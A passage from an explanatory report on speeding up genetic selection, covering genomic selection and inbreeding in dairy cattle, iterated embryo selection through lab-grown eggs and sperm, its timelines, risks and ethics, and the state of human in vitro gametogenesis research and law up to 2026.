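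The simulation also included a compromise, in which males became parents at 30 weeks and females at 60, after breeders had measured their early egg production. Yearly gain rose by 21 percent, accuracy fell only to 0.73, and the yearly increase in inbreeding hardly changed. The compromise used more parents per generation than the other programmes, which helped keep inbreeding down.

### Inbreeding

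When an animal's parents share an ancestor, it can inherit the same stretch of DNA from both of them. This makes it more likely to have two copies of a harmful recessive variant, which causes trouble only in that case. Inbreeding also reduces the genetic variation that later selection depends on. A low rate of inbreeding per generation can become a high rate per year if generations are short.

In French Holsteins, inbreeding measured from DNA rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before the change and by 0.55 points a year after it, nearly seven times as fast. Shorter generations roughly doubled the yearly rate. The rest of the increase came from more inbreeding per generation, which went from 0.39 to 1.36 points. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations recommends a limit of 1 percent per generation. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues suspect that breeders relied too heavily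 on a few elite bulls, many of them American. The two national breeds had no significant increase on the same measure, although pedigree records showed one for Normande. So faster cycles don't have to cause a sharp rise in inbreeding if breeders use enough different bulls.

Estimates of the rise in inbreeding in North America depend on the measure. VanRaden, in *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations*, reports that pedigree inbreeding in US Holstein cows rose from 5.6 percent in 2009 to 6.6 percent in 2015. That is 0.17 percentage points a year, about the same as between 1985 and 2000. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that inbreeding measured from the DNA of North American Holsteins rose from 12 percent in 2011 to 15 percent in 2016. Pedigree inbreeding is the level expected from an animal's known ancestors,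 while DNA shows which stretches the animal actually inherited as identical copies from both parents.

Inbreeding has continued to rise. Cowsmo's *CDN Inbreeding Update* (2022) gives an average of 8.86 percent for Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2021, and The Bullvine's *Holstein's $40,500 Inbreeding Bill* gives 9.99 percent for those born in 2024. Both figures come from pedigrees, and together they show a rise of nearly 0.4 percentage points a year.

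So far, the gains have exceeded the losses. Hoard's Dairyman's *Impact of inbreeding* reports an analysis by the geneticist John Cole, who found that selection on Net Merit improves Holsteins faster than inbreeding harms them, although the effect of inbreeding on individual traits remains negative. Breeders who select on an index can also miss problems in traits it does not include. In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco list informal industry reports of more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle. They leave open whether the cause is recessive genes or variants that improve one trait while harming another. These reports are weak evidence, but they concern the kind of harm that breeders would notice only after the animals had grown up.

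### The remaining wait in cattle

By 2025, breeders had achieved most of the possible reduction in the generation interval. Cole writes in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that generation intervals are approaching their biological minimum and will probably not fall further without advanced laboratory methods, such as the proposed breeding of cattle embryos in a dish. Some bulls now father other bulls at 18 months, according to the Penn State article. A young bull produces only 35 to 50 percent as much sperm as a mature one, so companies that use bulls this young have to house more of them.

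Fast breeding still requires measuring animals. The US database holds DNA results from more than 10 million animals, and Cole considers it essential to keep collecting performance records. Breeders no longer wait for records from a bull's daughters before using his sons, but those records still arrive a few years later and improve the predictions for the next animals.

### What carries over to humans

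Dairy breeders saved most of their time by no longer waiting to test a bull's offspring. Human parents can't save time this way because couples choosing among embryos already rely on DNA. Parents could still shorten the generation interval by having children earlier, but lowering their average age from 27 to 20 would raise genetic gain per year by only 35 percent at the same accuracy. The average age of the fathers of American bulls fell much more, by almost two-thirds.

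The cattle figures also let us compare how much humans lose through weaker selection with how much they lose through slower generations. In Lee and colleagues' account of Korean breeding, 2 of every 40 young bulls and 9 of every 10 heifers become parents. The selection intensities are 2.06 for bulls and 0.20 for heifers, and they average 1.13 because each parent contributes half of a calf's genes. Choosing the best of five embryos has an intensity of 1.16, but embryos from one couple vary only about 0.71 times as much as the whole population, so the comparable figure is 0.82.

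With equally accurate scores, the cattle would gain 1.4 times as much per generation as the humans. Cattle generations average 6.2 years and human generations are 4.4 times as long, so the cattle would gain six times as much per year. Slow reproduction therefore matters far more than the limited choice among embryos, if every couple takes part. Farmers come close to full participation because one bull can father thousands of calves by artificial insemination, but no human programme could prevent most men from becoming fathers.

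For the same reason, ordinary embryo selection should not cause the Holsteins' inbreeding problem. Each couple still has its own children, so the number of people passing on their genes stays large. The risk would appear if many families used eggs or sperm from the same few donors.

Prediction accuracy is harder to maintain in humans, whose health and ability take decades to show. Milk yield is easy to measure, and farmers can start recording it when a cow is two, although it depends on many genes and has a heritability of only about 0.28 in Lee and colleagues' data. In the hen simulation, traits that appeared later in life had lower accuracy in every programme, and selecting parents before those traits could be measured reduced it further. A wrong prediction about an embryo also affects a person for life, whereas a breeder can stop using a bull if its prediction turns out to be wrong.

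Cattle also need no schooling. A heifer has her first calf and starts giving milk at about two, so a farmer begins to benefit from a better calf about two years after its birth. A person who needs 25 years to become a skilled adult takes more than twelve times as long.

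## Many generations of selection in a dish

*Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* notes that pregnancy and the wait for sexual maturity still limit the speed of cattle breeding. Iterated embryo selection would avoid both waits by breeding from embryos instead of adults. It relies on in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), the making of eggs or sperm in the laboratory from stem cells that can turn into any tissue in the body. Biologists have bred live mice using IVG.

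### Where the idea came from

Animal breeders came close to the idea long before anyone proposed it for people. *History of Iterated Embryo Selection*, an online literature survey, starts with Betteridge and colleagues, who suggested in 1989 that breeders could mature eggs from unborn calves and fertilise them with sperm from top bulls. Repeating this with a different bull each time would soon bring a line of embryos up to the bulls' average. But nobody could yet read an embryo's DNA, so breeders would have had to pause regularly to let calves be born and measure them.

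Georges and Massey removed that wait in 1991 by adding genetic markers, which are variants that breeders can test for before birth. They expected each generation to take three to six months, but their scheme still needed a growing calf to supply the eggs. In 1998, Haley and Visscher proposed doing without the calf by growing cells from embryos, choosing among the cultures by their markers, making the cells divide as they do when forming eggs and sperm, and combining the resulting cells into new embryos. No animal would be born until the last round. They called this "whizzogenetics", and other researchers almost entirely forgot it.

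Shulman (2009) independently described the same loop for humans in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* He wrote the note for The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website run by MIRI. Haley and Visscher had already published a diagram of the technique for livestock, though MIRI presents Shulman's note as the first description of it.

### One round, step by step

Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper sets out four steps, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* reprints:

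1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should mature in six months or less.
3. Fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make the next batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic change is large enough.

A doctor would then transfer an embryo from the final batch to a woman's womb.

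*In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013) estimated how long each stage might take in humans. Sparrow, a philosopher, consulted biologists, but nobody had a working method to time, so most of the figures come from how long the same processes take in the body.

| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Making sperm from stem cells | 35 to 70 days |
| Making eggs from stem cells | up to about six months, perhaps less |
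| Fertilising the eggs and growing embryos that can yield stem cells | 7 days |
| Growing a usable colony of stem cells | at least 28 days, possibly several months |
| Reading the DNA | at the same time as growing the colony |

Sparrow settled on four to six months for a whole round. Making eggs is the slowest step, and every round needs them, so making sperm faster would save no time unless eggs could also be made faster.

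Sparrow imagined a ten-year programme of 20 to 30 rounds. Its first children would need another 25 years to grow up, so they would be skilled adults 35 years after the start. Thirty rounds in ordinary families, at about 27 years a generation, would take 808 years.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes a shorter programme of perhaps a dozen rounds in about a year. That is too optimistic, because even Sparrow's shortest stages add up to 70 days, so a dozen rounds would take at least 2.3 years. At four to six months each, they would take four to six years. Including the time needed to grow up, the total would be between 27 and 31 years.

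### Testing the claim of a 15-fold gain

Hou and colleagues calculate that breeding cattle embryos in a dish could produce 15 times as much genetic gain per year as genomic selection does. They get this figure by dividing the length of a generation under genomic selection, about 30 months, by the length of one in the dish, which would be about two months. They expect 30 to 40 times the gain of the older method, which requires waiting to evaluate a bull's daughters.

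This calculation changes only generation length (L) in the breeder's equation and holds selection intensity (i), selection accuracy (r) and the genetic standard deviation (σ) fixed. Hou and colleagues state that the figure applies only "if other selection factors are the same."

Two months may be too short even for L. *Livestock embryonic stem cells for reproductive biotechniques and genetic improvement* allows about four weeks to make embryos and derive stem cells, and another three months to mature the eggs and sperm. A cycle of three to four months would be 7.5 to 10 times as fast as genomic selection. *Advances in porcine stem cell research and their applications in agriculture* reports a simulation of Holstein breeding with a similar cycle, in which selection in a dish produced about 100 generations in 25 years, compared with 10 for genomic selection. *Nuclear transfer and the development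 of genetically modified/gene edited livestock* also gives a tenfold gain.

However, 30 months is a short interval for cattle, and only the parents of elite bulls are that young. Across all four groups of American Holstein parents, the average age in 2011–2016 was 3.7 years, so a cycle of three and a half months would be about 13 times as fast.

Selection intensity (i) could rise if laboratories make more embryos at once, and Hou and colleagues expect them to make 100,000 or even a million. But choosing the best of a million instead of the best of a thousand raises i only from about 3.2 to 4.9.

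Accuracy (r) would fall as the rounds went by without new measurements of grown animals, and σ would fall as selection used up the variation. If r fell by half and σ by a fifth, a cycle of three and a half months would give a yearly gain about 3.4 times that of genomic selection (30 / 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). The dish would lose its advantage only if the product of r and σ fell by 88 percent. A large speed-up is therefore plausible, but the 15-fold figure from Hou and colleagues holds only if nothing else gets worse.

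Even in cattle, the time needed to raise an animal reduces the speed advantage of selection in a dish from 15 times to four. Six two-month rounds in a dish take a year, and pregnancy and growth add about two years and nine months before the first cow gives milk, so a farmer would wait 3.75 years. Six rounds of genomic selection, counted the same way, would take about 15 years.

### How many donors, and how many parents in each round

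If a laboratory started with one couple, all the embryos in the first round would be brothers and sisters. Crossing two of them would give embryos with two identical copies of a quarter of their DNA, on average. To avoid shared ancestors completely, the laboratory would need two donors for one round, four for two rounds and 4,096 for twelve.

A long programme therefore has to accept some inbreeding. Shulman and Bostrom give two ways to limit the harm. The laboratory can start with many donors, or it can use part of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants, which leaves less selection for the target trait.

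A few donors are enough to supply most of the common variation. A group of N unrelated people carries, on average, 1 − 1/(2N) of the genetic variation in their population, or 95 percent for ten people. Rare variants need a larger group. If a variant makes up 1 percent of the copies in the population, the chance that at least one donor carries it is 18 percent with ten donors and 63 percent with fifty. Selection can combine only the variants that the donors carry, unless the laboratory adds new donors or edits in the missing variants.

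Variation also shrinks from round to round. When a laboratory chooses N embryos as the next parents, chance alone removes about 1/(2N) of the remaining variation. Choosing fewer parents means choosing better ones, but it uses up the variation faster. The table compares three policies for a laboratory that makes 1,000 embryos in every round, assuming constant accuracy. Total gains are shown relative to the gain from choosing ten parents, which is set at 100.

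| Parents chosen per round | Variation left after 12 rounds | Total gain after 5 rounds | After 12 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 102 | 90 | 70 |
| 10 | 54% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 89% | 81 | 87 | 102 |

The best number of parents depends on how long the programme will run. Over five rounds, using four parents is slightly better than using ten. Over 30 rounds, using four loses almost a third of the gain. Using fifty eventually produces more gain than using ten, but only after many rounds of slower progress. The real losses would be larger, because the embryos with the best scores are often close relatives and because selection itself reduces variation. Cattle researchers seem to be planning to use many parents, the more cautious policy, since *Recent advancements* describes choosing tens or hundreds of cell lines per round.

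Sparrow suggests restoring variation by bringing in new donors or crossing the latest embryos with frozen ones from earlier rounds. New donors would set the programme back a little. If one parent in ten is an unselected newcomer, the next batch loses about a tenth of the gain so far, which after ten equal rounds is one round's gain. A laboratory can make up that round in a few months, whereas families would need a generation.

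### Errors that build up in cultured cells

Cells pick up new mutations as they multiply in a dish. Most are harmless, but a few can do harm. Hou and colleagues cite mutation rates about ten times as high as those in cells that form eggs and sperm inside the body, and dozens to several hundred new single-letter changes per generation. At 100 changes a round, an embryo from the twelfth round would carry about 1,200. An ordinary child has around a hundred, according to Berkeley Genomics Project's *Methods for strong human germline engineering*.

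Twelve ordinary generations would also add about 1,200 mutations, but over three centuries, and people with the most harmful ones would often die young or have no children. Hou and colleagues warn that harmful mutations could accumulate in a dish before anyone saw their effects. Culture can even favour some of these mutations, because the cells that multiply fastest come to outnumber the rest. According to the Berkeley Genomics Project, many laboratory lines of stem cells carry mutations associated with cancer.

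Laboratories could look for damaged DNA in every round and discard the affected embryos. This would reduce selection intensity only slightly. If damage ruled out half of 1,000 embryos, choosing the best of the remaining 500 would lower i from 3.2 to 3.0. But it would be hard to recognise which new mutations are harmful, since scientists will never have seen many of them before.

Sparrow worries more about epigenetic errors. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags that help control which genes are active, and a healthy embryo needs the egg and sperm to each carry their own pattern of marks. A small error that does no harm in one round might grow over many rounds until the cells could no longer make eggs or sperm, or until it would be irresponsible to use the embryos. Sparrow also gives reasons for hope. The body resets most of these marks when it forms eggs and sperm, and a laboratory would use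 only embryos that developed normally. But checking how embryos develop can't catch an error whose effects appear only in childhood or later.

### Methods with few or no repeated generations

The Berkeley Genomics Project's overview compares several proposed methods for making large genetic changes without breeding many generations of embryos. Its author is not a biologist and estimates each method's strength using simplified simulations, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the exact figures.

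In chromosome selection, a laboratory would take the better copy of each chromosome from each parent and assemble them in one cell. If all 23 pairs were the same size, this would raise the score by about 3.8 standard deviations. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises it by about 1.1, so chromosome selection would match three or four rounds of embryo selection in one step. Those rounds would take about a century in ordinary families but less than two years in a laboratory with six-month cycles, so chromosome selection would save far less time over iterated embryo selection than over selection once per generation.

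Iterated meiotic selection repeats only part of the reproductive cycle. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. A laboratory would choose among the resulting cells, fuse the best ones and induce meiosis again. This could shorten each round because the cells would not have to become mature eggs until the end.

Editing many sites at once would require no breeding. Its speed depends on how many changes a cell can survive and on whether scientists know which variants to change. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumed about five safe edits, each worth about 0.2 IQ points, and estimated that as few as one in ten would hit a variant that affects the trait. By that estimate, one round of editing would achieve almost nothing. In 2019, researchers raised the record for repeated edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, though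 it was unclear whether the same method could change thousands of different variants. The Berkeley Genomics Project expects editing to overtake selection once laboratories can safely change many hundreds of sites.

All these methods shorten only the laboratory stage. Replacing twelve six-month rounds with a single step would save at most six years. When a method first works could easily matter more. If chromosome selection took ten years longer to invent than IVG, IVG would still produce skilled adults first, despite its slower laboratory stage.

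The Berkeley Genomics Project argues that the main bottleneck for these methods is giving the finished cell the right epigenetic marks, rather than making the desired genome. It cites Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In that experiment, 277 attempts produced 29 transferable embryos and only one lamb. Chromosome selection might avoid much of this problem by using chromosomes that already carry the marks of natural eggs or sperm, but nobody yet knows how to move whole chromosomes between cells reliably enough.

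### Children whose genetic parents were never born

Skipping generations raises an ethical problem that ordinary embryo selection does not. The genetic parents of a child from the twelfth round would only ever have been embryos or cells in a dish. Sparrow calls such children "orphaned at conception". Their nearest relatives to have been born would be the donors, many generations back. If twenty donors contributed equally, each would supply about 5 percent of the child's DNA, slightly less than a great-great-grandparent does.

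Sparrow doubts that this would necessarily harm the child. Children conceived by IVF or with donated sperm generally do well if the people who raise them love them, and Sparrow suggests that having no genetic parents might even be easier than knowing that they abandoned you. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, an online discussion of the paper, makes a similar point about adoption. But the philosopher David Velleman argues that it is wrong to create children who will be cut off from their genetic relatives, and Sparrow accepts that this would be a substantial objection if correct. Evidence from donor conception can only partly address it, because at least one genetic parent usually raises those children.

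The loss of relatedness also weakens the case for the technique. People who can't conceive often want IVG because they want a genetic child, but many rounds of selection would not give them one. They could combine their own egg or sperm with one from the selected line, but the child would receive only about half of the line's advantage. Sparrow concludes that enhancement alone would have to justify the practice. Shulman and Bostrom expect laboratories to spread the cost of one programme over many children, who would then be more closely related to each other than to the parents raising them.

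*Multiplex parenting* (Palacios-González, Harris and Testa, 2014) defends a much shorter version, called a "generational shortcut". Four people who want to raise a child together would make two embryos, one from each pair. A laboratory would grow stem cells from both, turn them into an egg and sperm, and combine these into a third embryo. Each of the four would contribute a quarter of the child's DNA and would genetically be a grandparent. Because this skips only one generation, the child is more closely related to the people raising it than it would be after a dozen rounds.

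They are more cautious about using cell lines from embryos that nobody intends to bring to birth. They leave open whether a child's interest in having a biological parent with a life story should outweigh the wishes of the people who want the child. If the embryo that supplied the cells were also born, the child would have such a parent, but that person would have become a parent without agreeing to it. They also warn that if many families used the same few cell lines, their descendants might have children together without knowing they were related.

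On safety, Palacios-González and colleagues rely partly on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A child conceived by a risky method would not have existed without it, so the method has not made that child worse off as long as the child's life is worth living. This argument explains why a particular child could not complain, but it doesn't justify running thirty untested rounds when a laboratory could run three and create different children at lower risk. Palacios-González and colleagues accept that there can be moral reasons to prefer having children in better circumstances, even though they would be different children.

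Another objection concerns the destruction of embryos. A programme that made 1,000 embryos in each of twelve rounds would create 12,000 and discard almost all of them. People who believe that embryos have the moral status of persons will regard this as a grave wrong that no gain in speed could justify. Others see early embryos as cells with no interests of their own. Sparrow takes no position on their status, but notes that some countries forbid creating embryos for research, which would prevent the technique from being developed there. He expects such bans to weaken, because doctors who want to treat infertility with IVG will first have to make and examine test embryos. Where a ban remains, however, waiting for the law to change could take longer than all the rounds of selection together.

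## Eggs and sperm from stem cells: how far the laboratory work has come

Selection in a dish depends on IVG, which biologists have achieved in mice, but no one has yet taken human stem cells all the way to a mature egg or sperm. Kotaro Sasaki, whose laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania works on sperm, told the university's veterinary school in 2026 that his team was "at the middle or maybe a little bit beyond the middle stage."

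### The path from stem cell to egg or sperm

For an infertile patient, a laboratory would reprogram skin or blood cells into stem cells. For repeated selection, it would take stem cells from the chosen embryos. The later steps are the same.

The stem cells must first become primordial germ cells, the ancestors of all eggs and sperm. An embryo forms a small number of these about two weeks after conception. *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a 2024 Asimov Press essay by a researcher in the field, reports that between 1 and 40 percent of human stem cells make this change in the laboratory, depending on the batch.

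In the body, primordial germ cells then move to the developing ovary or testis, multiply from a few dozen to millions and erase most of their epigenetic marks. In a female fetus they become oogonia, the last stage before meiosis. Meiosis starts before birth, when each chromosome pairs with its partner, and then pauses for years or decades. Support cells surround each early egg to form a follicle. After puberty, some follicles grow, and their support cells feed the egg until it is about a tenth of a millimetre across, the largest cell in the human body. As it grows, the egg acquires a new set of epigenetic marks.

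Male germ cells do not begin meiosis until puberty. They become spermatogonia, which include the stem cells that supply sperm throughout adult life. A testis is harder to imitate than a follicle because sperm develop inside long, thin tubes, which total about 600 metres in each testis.

### Mouse eggs made entirely in culture

Hikabe, Hamazaki and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstitution in vitro of the entire cycle*, made mouse eggs from stem cells without putting the cells into a live animal before fertilisation. Some of the stem cells came from the tail tips of adult mice. The team turned stem cells into germ cells in about six days, then mixed them with support cells from the ovaries of mouse fetuses to make small artificial ovaries. Early eggs developed there over three weeks, then took 11 days to grow and one day to mature. The whole process took about 40 days.

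Each artificial ovary gave 55 fully grown eggs on average. About 29 percent of these matured, and 78 percent of the mature eggs had the right number of chromosomes, which leaves about 12 usable eggs per ovary. Sperm fertilised the laboratory eggs about as often as natural eggs, but the embryos often stopped developing. According to Asimov Press, only 1 to 3 percent of mouse eggs made in the laboratory can produce pups, and faulty epigenetic marks are a major reason. The pups that Hikabe and colleagues raised grew up normally, had offspring of their own and were still healthy at 11 months.

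If human eggs made from stem cells had the same success rate at first, 1 to 3 percent, a couple would need 33 to 100 of them on average for one birth. About 30 percent of natural eggs from a woman at peak fertility develop properly after fertilisation, so the couple would need only three or four of those.

Hikabe and colleagues also completed the cycle that repeated selection requires. They derived new stem cell lines from 37 of 51 embryos made with laboratory-grown eggs, then grew a second generation of mature eggs from one of these lines. Because this 73 percent success rate is far higher than the share of embryos that could have become pups, they suspect that some of the lines were defective. A laboratory could run several rounds of selection on such lines and discover only at the end that they cannot produce a healthy animal.

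Making sperm from stem cells took longer to establish. A Chinese team announced that it had made rudimentary mouse sperm in a dish and bred offspring from them. Scientific American reported doubts from the Kyoto biologist Takashi Shinohara, who pointed out that laboratories had struggled to repeat several earlier claims. The introduction to a recent pig study, *One‐Step Induction of Oogonia‐Like and Pro‐Spermatogonia‐Like Cells From Porcine Pluripotent Stem Cells*, lists both functional eggs and functional sperm among the cells biologists can make from mouse stem cells without a live host.

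### Human eggs, from 2018 to 2026

The first reliable methods for making human primordial germ cells date from 2015. Yamashiro et al. (2018), in *Generation of human oogonia from induced pluripotent stem cells in vitro*, grew such cells among support cells from the ovaries of mouse embryos. After about four months, the human cells resembled oogonia and had erased their old epigenetic marks, but they had not begun meiosis.

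Growing cells this way was inefficient and hard to scale up. In *In vitro reconstitution of epigenetic reprogramming in the human germ line*, Murase, Yokogawa and colleagues (2024) replaced the ovarian cells with a signalling protein called BMP2. The share of marked sites in the cells' DNA fell from about 85 percent to as low as 10 percent, close to the level in the embryo. In the best cultures, each starting cell produced about ten billion others over 140 days, and the team could freeze the cells and grow them again later. A selection programme using this method would have enough egg precursors. But the reset was incomplete on one of the two X chromosomes in female cells, and the few cells that moved towards meiosis did so abnormally.

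A team at Oregon Health & Science University has tried to avoid this long development by removing the chromosomes from a donated egg, inserting the nucleus of a skin cell and making the egg discard half of the new chromosomes. *Induction of somatic cell haploidy by premature cell division* (Mikhalchenko, Marti Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) found that mouse chromosomes often separated correctly when the skin cells came from inbred mice, whose two copies of each chromosome are nearly identical, but rarely when they came from hybrid mice. According to the review *In vitro gametogenesis*, between 0 of 118 and 3 of 81 transferred embryos became live mice, depending on the strains.

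People are more like the hybrids, since their two copies of each chromosome come from unrelated parents. In 2025 the Oregon team used the method to make human eggs that sperm could fertilise, but the eggs had chromosome errors. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes the work as preliminary. If each of the 23 pairs separated at random, only about one egg in eight million would get exactly one chromosome from every pair. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so even a perfected version of the method could not supply thousands of embryos per round.

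In June 2026 the American company Conception announced early human eggs that had developed along the natural path. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes turning blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into germ cells and ovarian support cells. Together these formed miniature ovaries, in which the germ cells entered meiosis and follicles appeared around the early eggs. The method used no mouse tissue, which removes a limitation of the earlier work. The eggs are not mature, and the evidence comes from the company itself. Whether they are the first depends on how "early egg" is defined, because the review *Mammalian in vitro gametogenesis* (2021) had already described human stem cells becoming "early oocytes", another word for eggs.

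Progress has been slower than people in the field expected. The 2024 Asimov Press essay expressed hope for the first laboratory-grown human eggs within a year or two. According to the essay, one reason for the slow pace is that experiments on human cells regularly take several months, so researchers can't test changes quickly. A laboratory can run three four-month experiments in a row in a year, compared with nine runs of the 40-day mouse process.

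### Human sperm and the disputed claims of 2026

In July 2026, Sasaki's team reported the most advanced sperm cells yet made from human stem cells. The team mixed human germ cells with support cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into live mice. The grafts grew on the mice's kidneys, according to *实验室培养精子* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report. The cells formed tubes like those of a testis, and after six months the human cells had become spermatogonia. Some began meiosis, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, but none became mature sperm.

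Macaque cells also failed to mature. Sasaki suspects that mouse support cells do not provide everything that human or monkey cells need. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who commented on the study, thinks the next step should be to use human support cells. Conception has already used human support cells in its work on the ovary.

Two months before the Pennsylvania paper, Paterna Biosciences (2026) announced that it had grown functional human sperm entirely outside the body and used them to fertilise human eggs and form embryos. The company's process starts with a small piece of a patient's testis (FemTech Insider) and uses sperm stem cells instead of reprogrammed cells (*Have we reached the reproductive frontier of lab-grown sperm?*). Paterna therefore claims to have completed only the last part of the path, starting roughly where the Pennsylvania cells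 stopped.

*Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses the scientific and safety problems that remain. Forming embryos is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Hikabe and colleagues' mouse eggs were also fertilised at normal rates, yet few could produce pups. Independent laboratories would need to repeat the work and examine the embryos' chromosomes and epigenetic marks.

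Even if the claim is correct, the method can't be used alone for repeated selection, because an embryo has no testis to sample. It would be useful combined with the Pennsylvania method, which could supply the spermatogonia, but someone would first have to show that those spermatogonia work normally. Sasaki hopes to test this in macaques.

### How long one human cycle would take

A human cycle includes stages that no laboratory has completed, so any estimate of its length has to combine measured times for the early stages with extrapolation. *GATA transcription factors, SOX17 and TFAP2C, drive the human germ-cell specification program* describes making human germ cells in six days and finding oogonia-like cells after another 77 days in artificial ovaries. Yamashiro et al. needed about 120 days for that second step.

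Human times for the later stages can be estimated by scaling up mouse times, based on how fast the two species develop. Mouse germ cells form about six and a half days after conception and begin meiosis about eight days later. Human germ cells form at around two weeks. In the fetal samples that Murase and colleagues analysed, cells about to enter meiosis appeared from week 9 and cells pairing their chromosomes from week 13. The same development therefore takes 7 to 11 weeks in humans, about 6 to 10 times as long as in mice.

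In Hikabe and colleagues' artificial ovaries, meiosis began around day 5 and the follicles were ready by day 21, so this stage took 16 days. For this stage and the 11 days of egg growth, the short estimate below is 6 times the original length and the long estimate is 10 times. The last two stages use Sparrow's 2013 figures, with "several months" for growing stem cells taken as 90 days.

| Stage | Short estimate (days) | Long estimate (days) | Basis |
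|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell to primordial germ cell | 6 | 6 | Measured in human cells |
| Germ cell to oogonium | 77 | 120 | Measured in human cells |
| Meiosis begins and follicles form | 96 | 160 | Mouse time × 6 to 10 |
| Egg grows to full size | 66 | 110 | Mouse time × 6 to 10 |
| Egg matures | 1 | 2 | Mouse time, and an assumed doubling |
| Fertilisation and embryo growth | 7 | 7 | Sparrow |
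| New stem cells grow | 28 | 90 | Sparrow |
| **Total** | **281** | **495** | |

A full cycle would therefore take about 9 to 16 months, rather than the four to six that Sparrow expected. Sperm would probably be ready in time, since they need about 250 days and the eggs need 246 to 398. The 250 days consist of the six months that the Pennsylvania cells took to become spermatogonia after transplantation, plus Sparrow's upper figure of 70 days for making sperm.

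The extrapolated stages make up more than half of the total, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several months. It also assumes that human follicles would start growing immediately, as the mouse follicles did, without the long pause before puberty. Asimov Press warns that imitating natural ovarian development exactly would take at least several years.

At this pace, five rounds of selection would take 3.8 to 6.8 years instead of the 2.5 years assumed in the earlier example. The total, including 25 years of growing up, would rise from 27.5 years to between 29 and 32.

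### Which stages could go faster

Human germ cells seem to develop at a largely human pace even among mouse cells. Yamashiro et al. grew them with the kind of mouse cells that help mouse germ cells become early eggs in three weeks, but the human cells took four months to reach an earlier stage. Poor signalling between mouse and human cells could explain part of the delay, but human cells were also slow in Murase and colleagues' cultures, which contained no ovarian cells. In two of those cultures, it took 92 and 140 days for nearly all the cells to switch on late germ-cell genes. In an embryo, germ cells complete their epigenetic reset five or six weeks after they form, so better cultures could shorten this stage considerably without exceeding the natural pace.

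Chemicals can speed it up further. In Murase and colleagues' cultures, the marks disappeared gradually because dividing cells did not fully copy them. In *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions* (2025), Pierson Smela, Adams and colleagues blocked the enzyme that copies the marks and switched on genes that promote meiosis. Within 15 days, 16 to 22 percent of the cells had gene activity like that of oogonia in meiosis, though they had never been primordial germ cells.

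The fast method produced defective cells. They erased their marks incompletely, and faulty chromosome pairing stopped them from finishing meiosis. If researchers could fix both problems, the method could replace the first two stages in the table and shorten the cycle by about a quarter, to between 213 and 384 days (7 to 13 months).

Meiosis, follicle formation and egg growth look harder to shorten. Even at normal mouse speed, laboratory culture disturbs meiosis. Hikabe and colleagues found incomplete chromosome pairing in 54 percent of the cells they examined at the relevant stage, compared with 5 percent in live mice. Biologists can make large egg-like cells from mouse stem cells without meiosis, but Asimov Press reports that these usually have the wrong number of chromosomes. Egg growth might still be shortened somewhat, since the egg mainly has to accumulate material from its support cells.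 Nobody has yet timed this stage in eggs made from human stem cells.

Murase and colleagues' frozen cells would also let a laboratory save months in the first round by preparing a stock of egg precursors from the original donors in advance. Later rounds would not benefit, because their cells have to come from embryos that do not exist until the previous round ends.

### Testing for safety

Clinics can count an embryo's chromosomes from a few cells, but they can't easily check its epigenetic marks without destroying it. Faulty marks can cause disorders such as Angelman syndrome, which severely impairs development, so Asimov Press considers the first laboratory-grown human eggs too risky to use. It expects regulators to require healthy births in monkeys or other primates before any human trial.

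These tests take longer in primates. Macaques reach sexual maturity at about four years old, so checking that animals from laboratory-made eggs grow up healthy and have healthy young would take about five years, including two pregnancies. The mice in Hikabe and colleagues' study passed the same test before they were a year old. Researchers must first make working macaque eggs and sperm, and the Pennsylvania team's macaque cells stopped developing at the same stage as its human cells.

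Suppose regulators then allowed a small trial but wanted the first children to reach age five before wider use. With a year for treatment and pregnancy, the whole test would take 11 years (5 + 1 + 5), longer than the five rounds of selection. Unlike the time in the dish, this delay would occur only once. But success after one round would not show that twelve rounds were safe, because errors can build up, so a regulator could reasonably require separate animal tests for embryos produced after many rounds.

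Mitochondrial donation, which combines the parents' chromosomes with a donor's healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce its energy), is a precedent. The review *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* reports that one version produced healthy monkeys with no detectable harm in long-term follow-up, and that Britain has permitted the treatment since 2015. IVG will probably face a harder test, because it recreates the egg's whole development instead of moving chromosomes between natural eggs.

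### The law in Britain and the United States

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets clinics treat patients only with eggs and sperm that come from ovaries or testes, so Parliament would have to change the law before anyone could have a child through IVG there. Licensed researchers may create embryos but must not grow them beyond 14 days. This limit alone would not prevent repeated selection, since an embryo can yield stem cells after about a week, but the regulator would still have to approve the purpose of the research.

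No federal law in the United States specifically forbids IVG, but a company would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it in patients. Since late 2015, Congress has used the FDA's annual budget to bar it from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable genetic modifications. According to Asimov Press, politicians used this ban to block trials of mitochondrial donation. The ban covers edited embryos, but it is less clear whether it covers embryos from unedited stem-cell eggs. Congress also bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so private or state money would have to fund the final tests of whether laboratory-made eggs work.

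## The first screened and edited children: how long it takes to learn what worked

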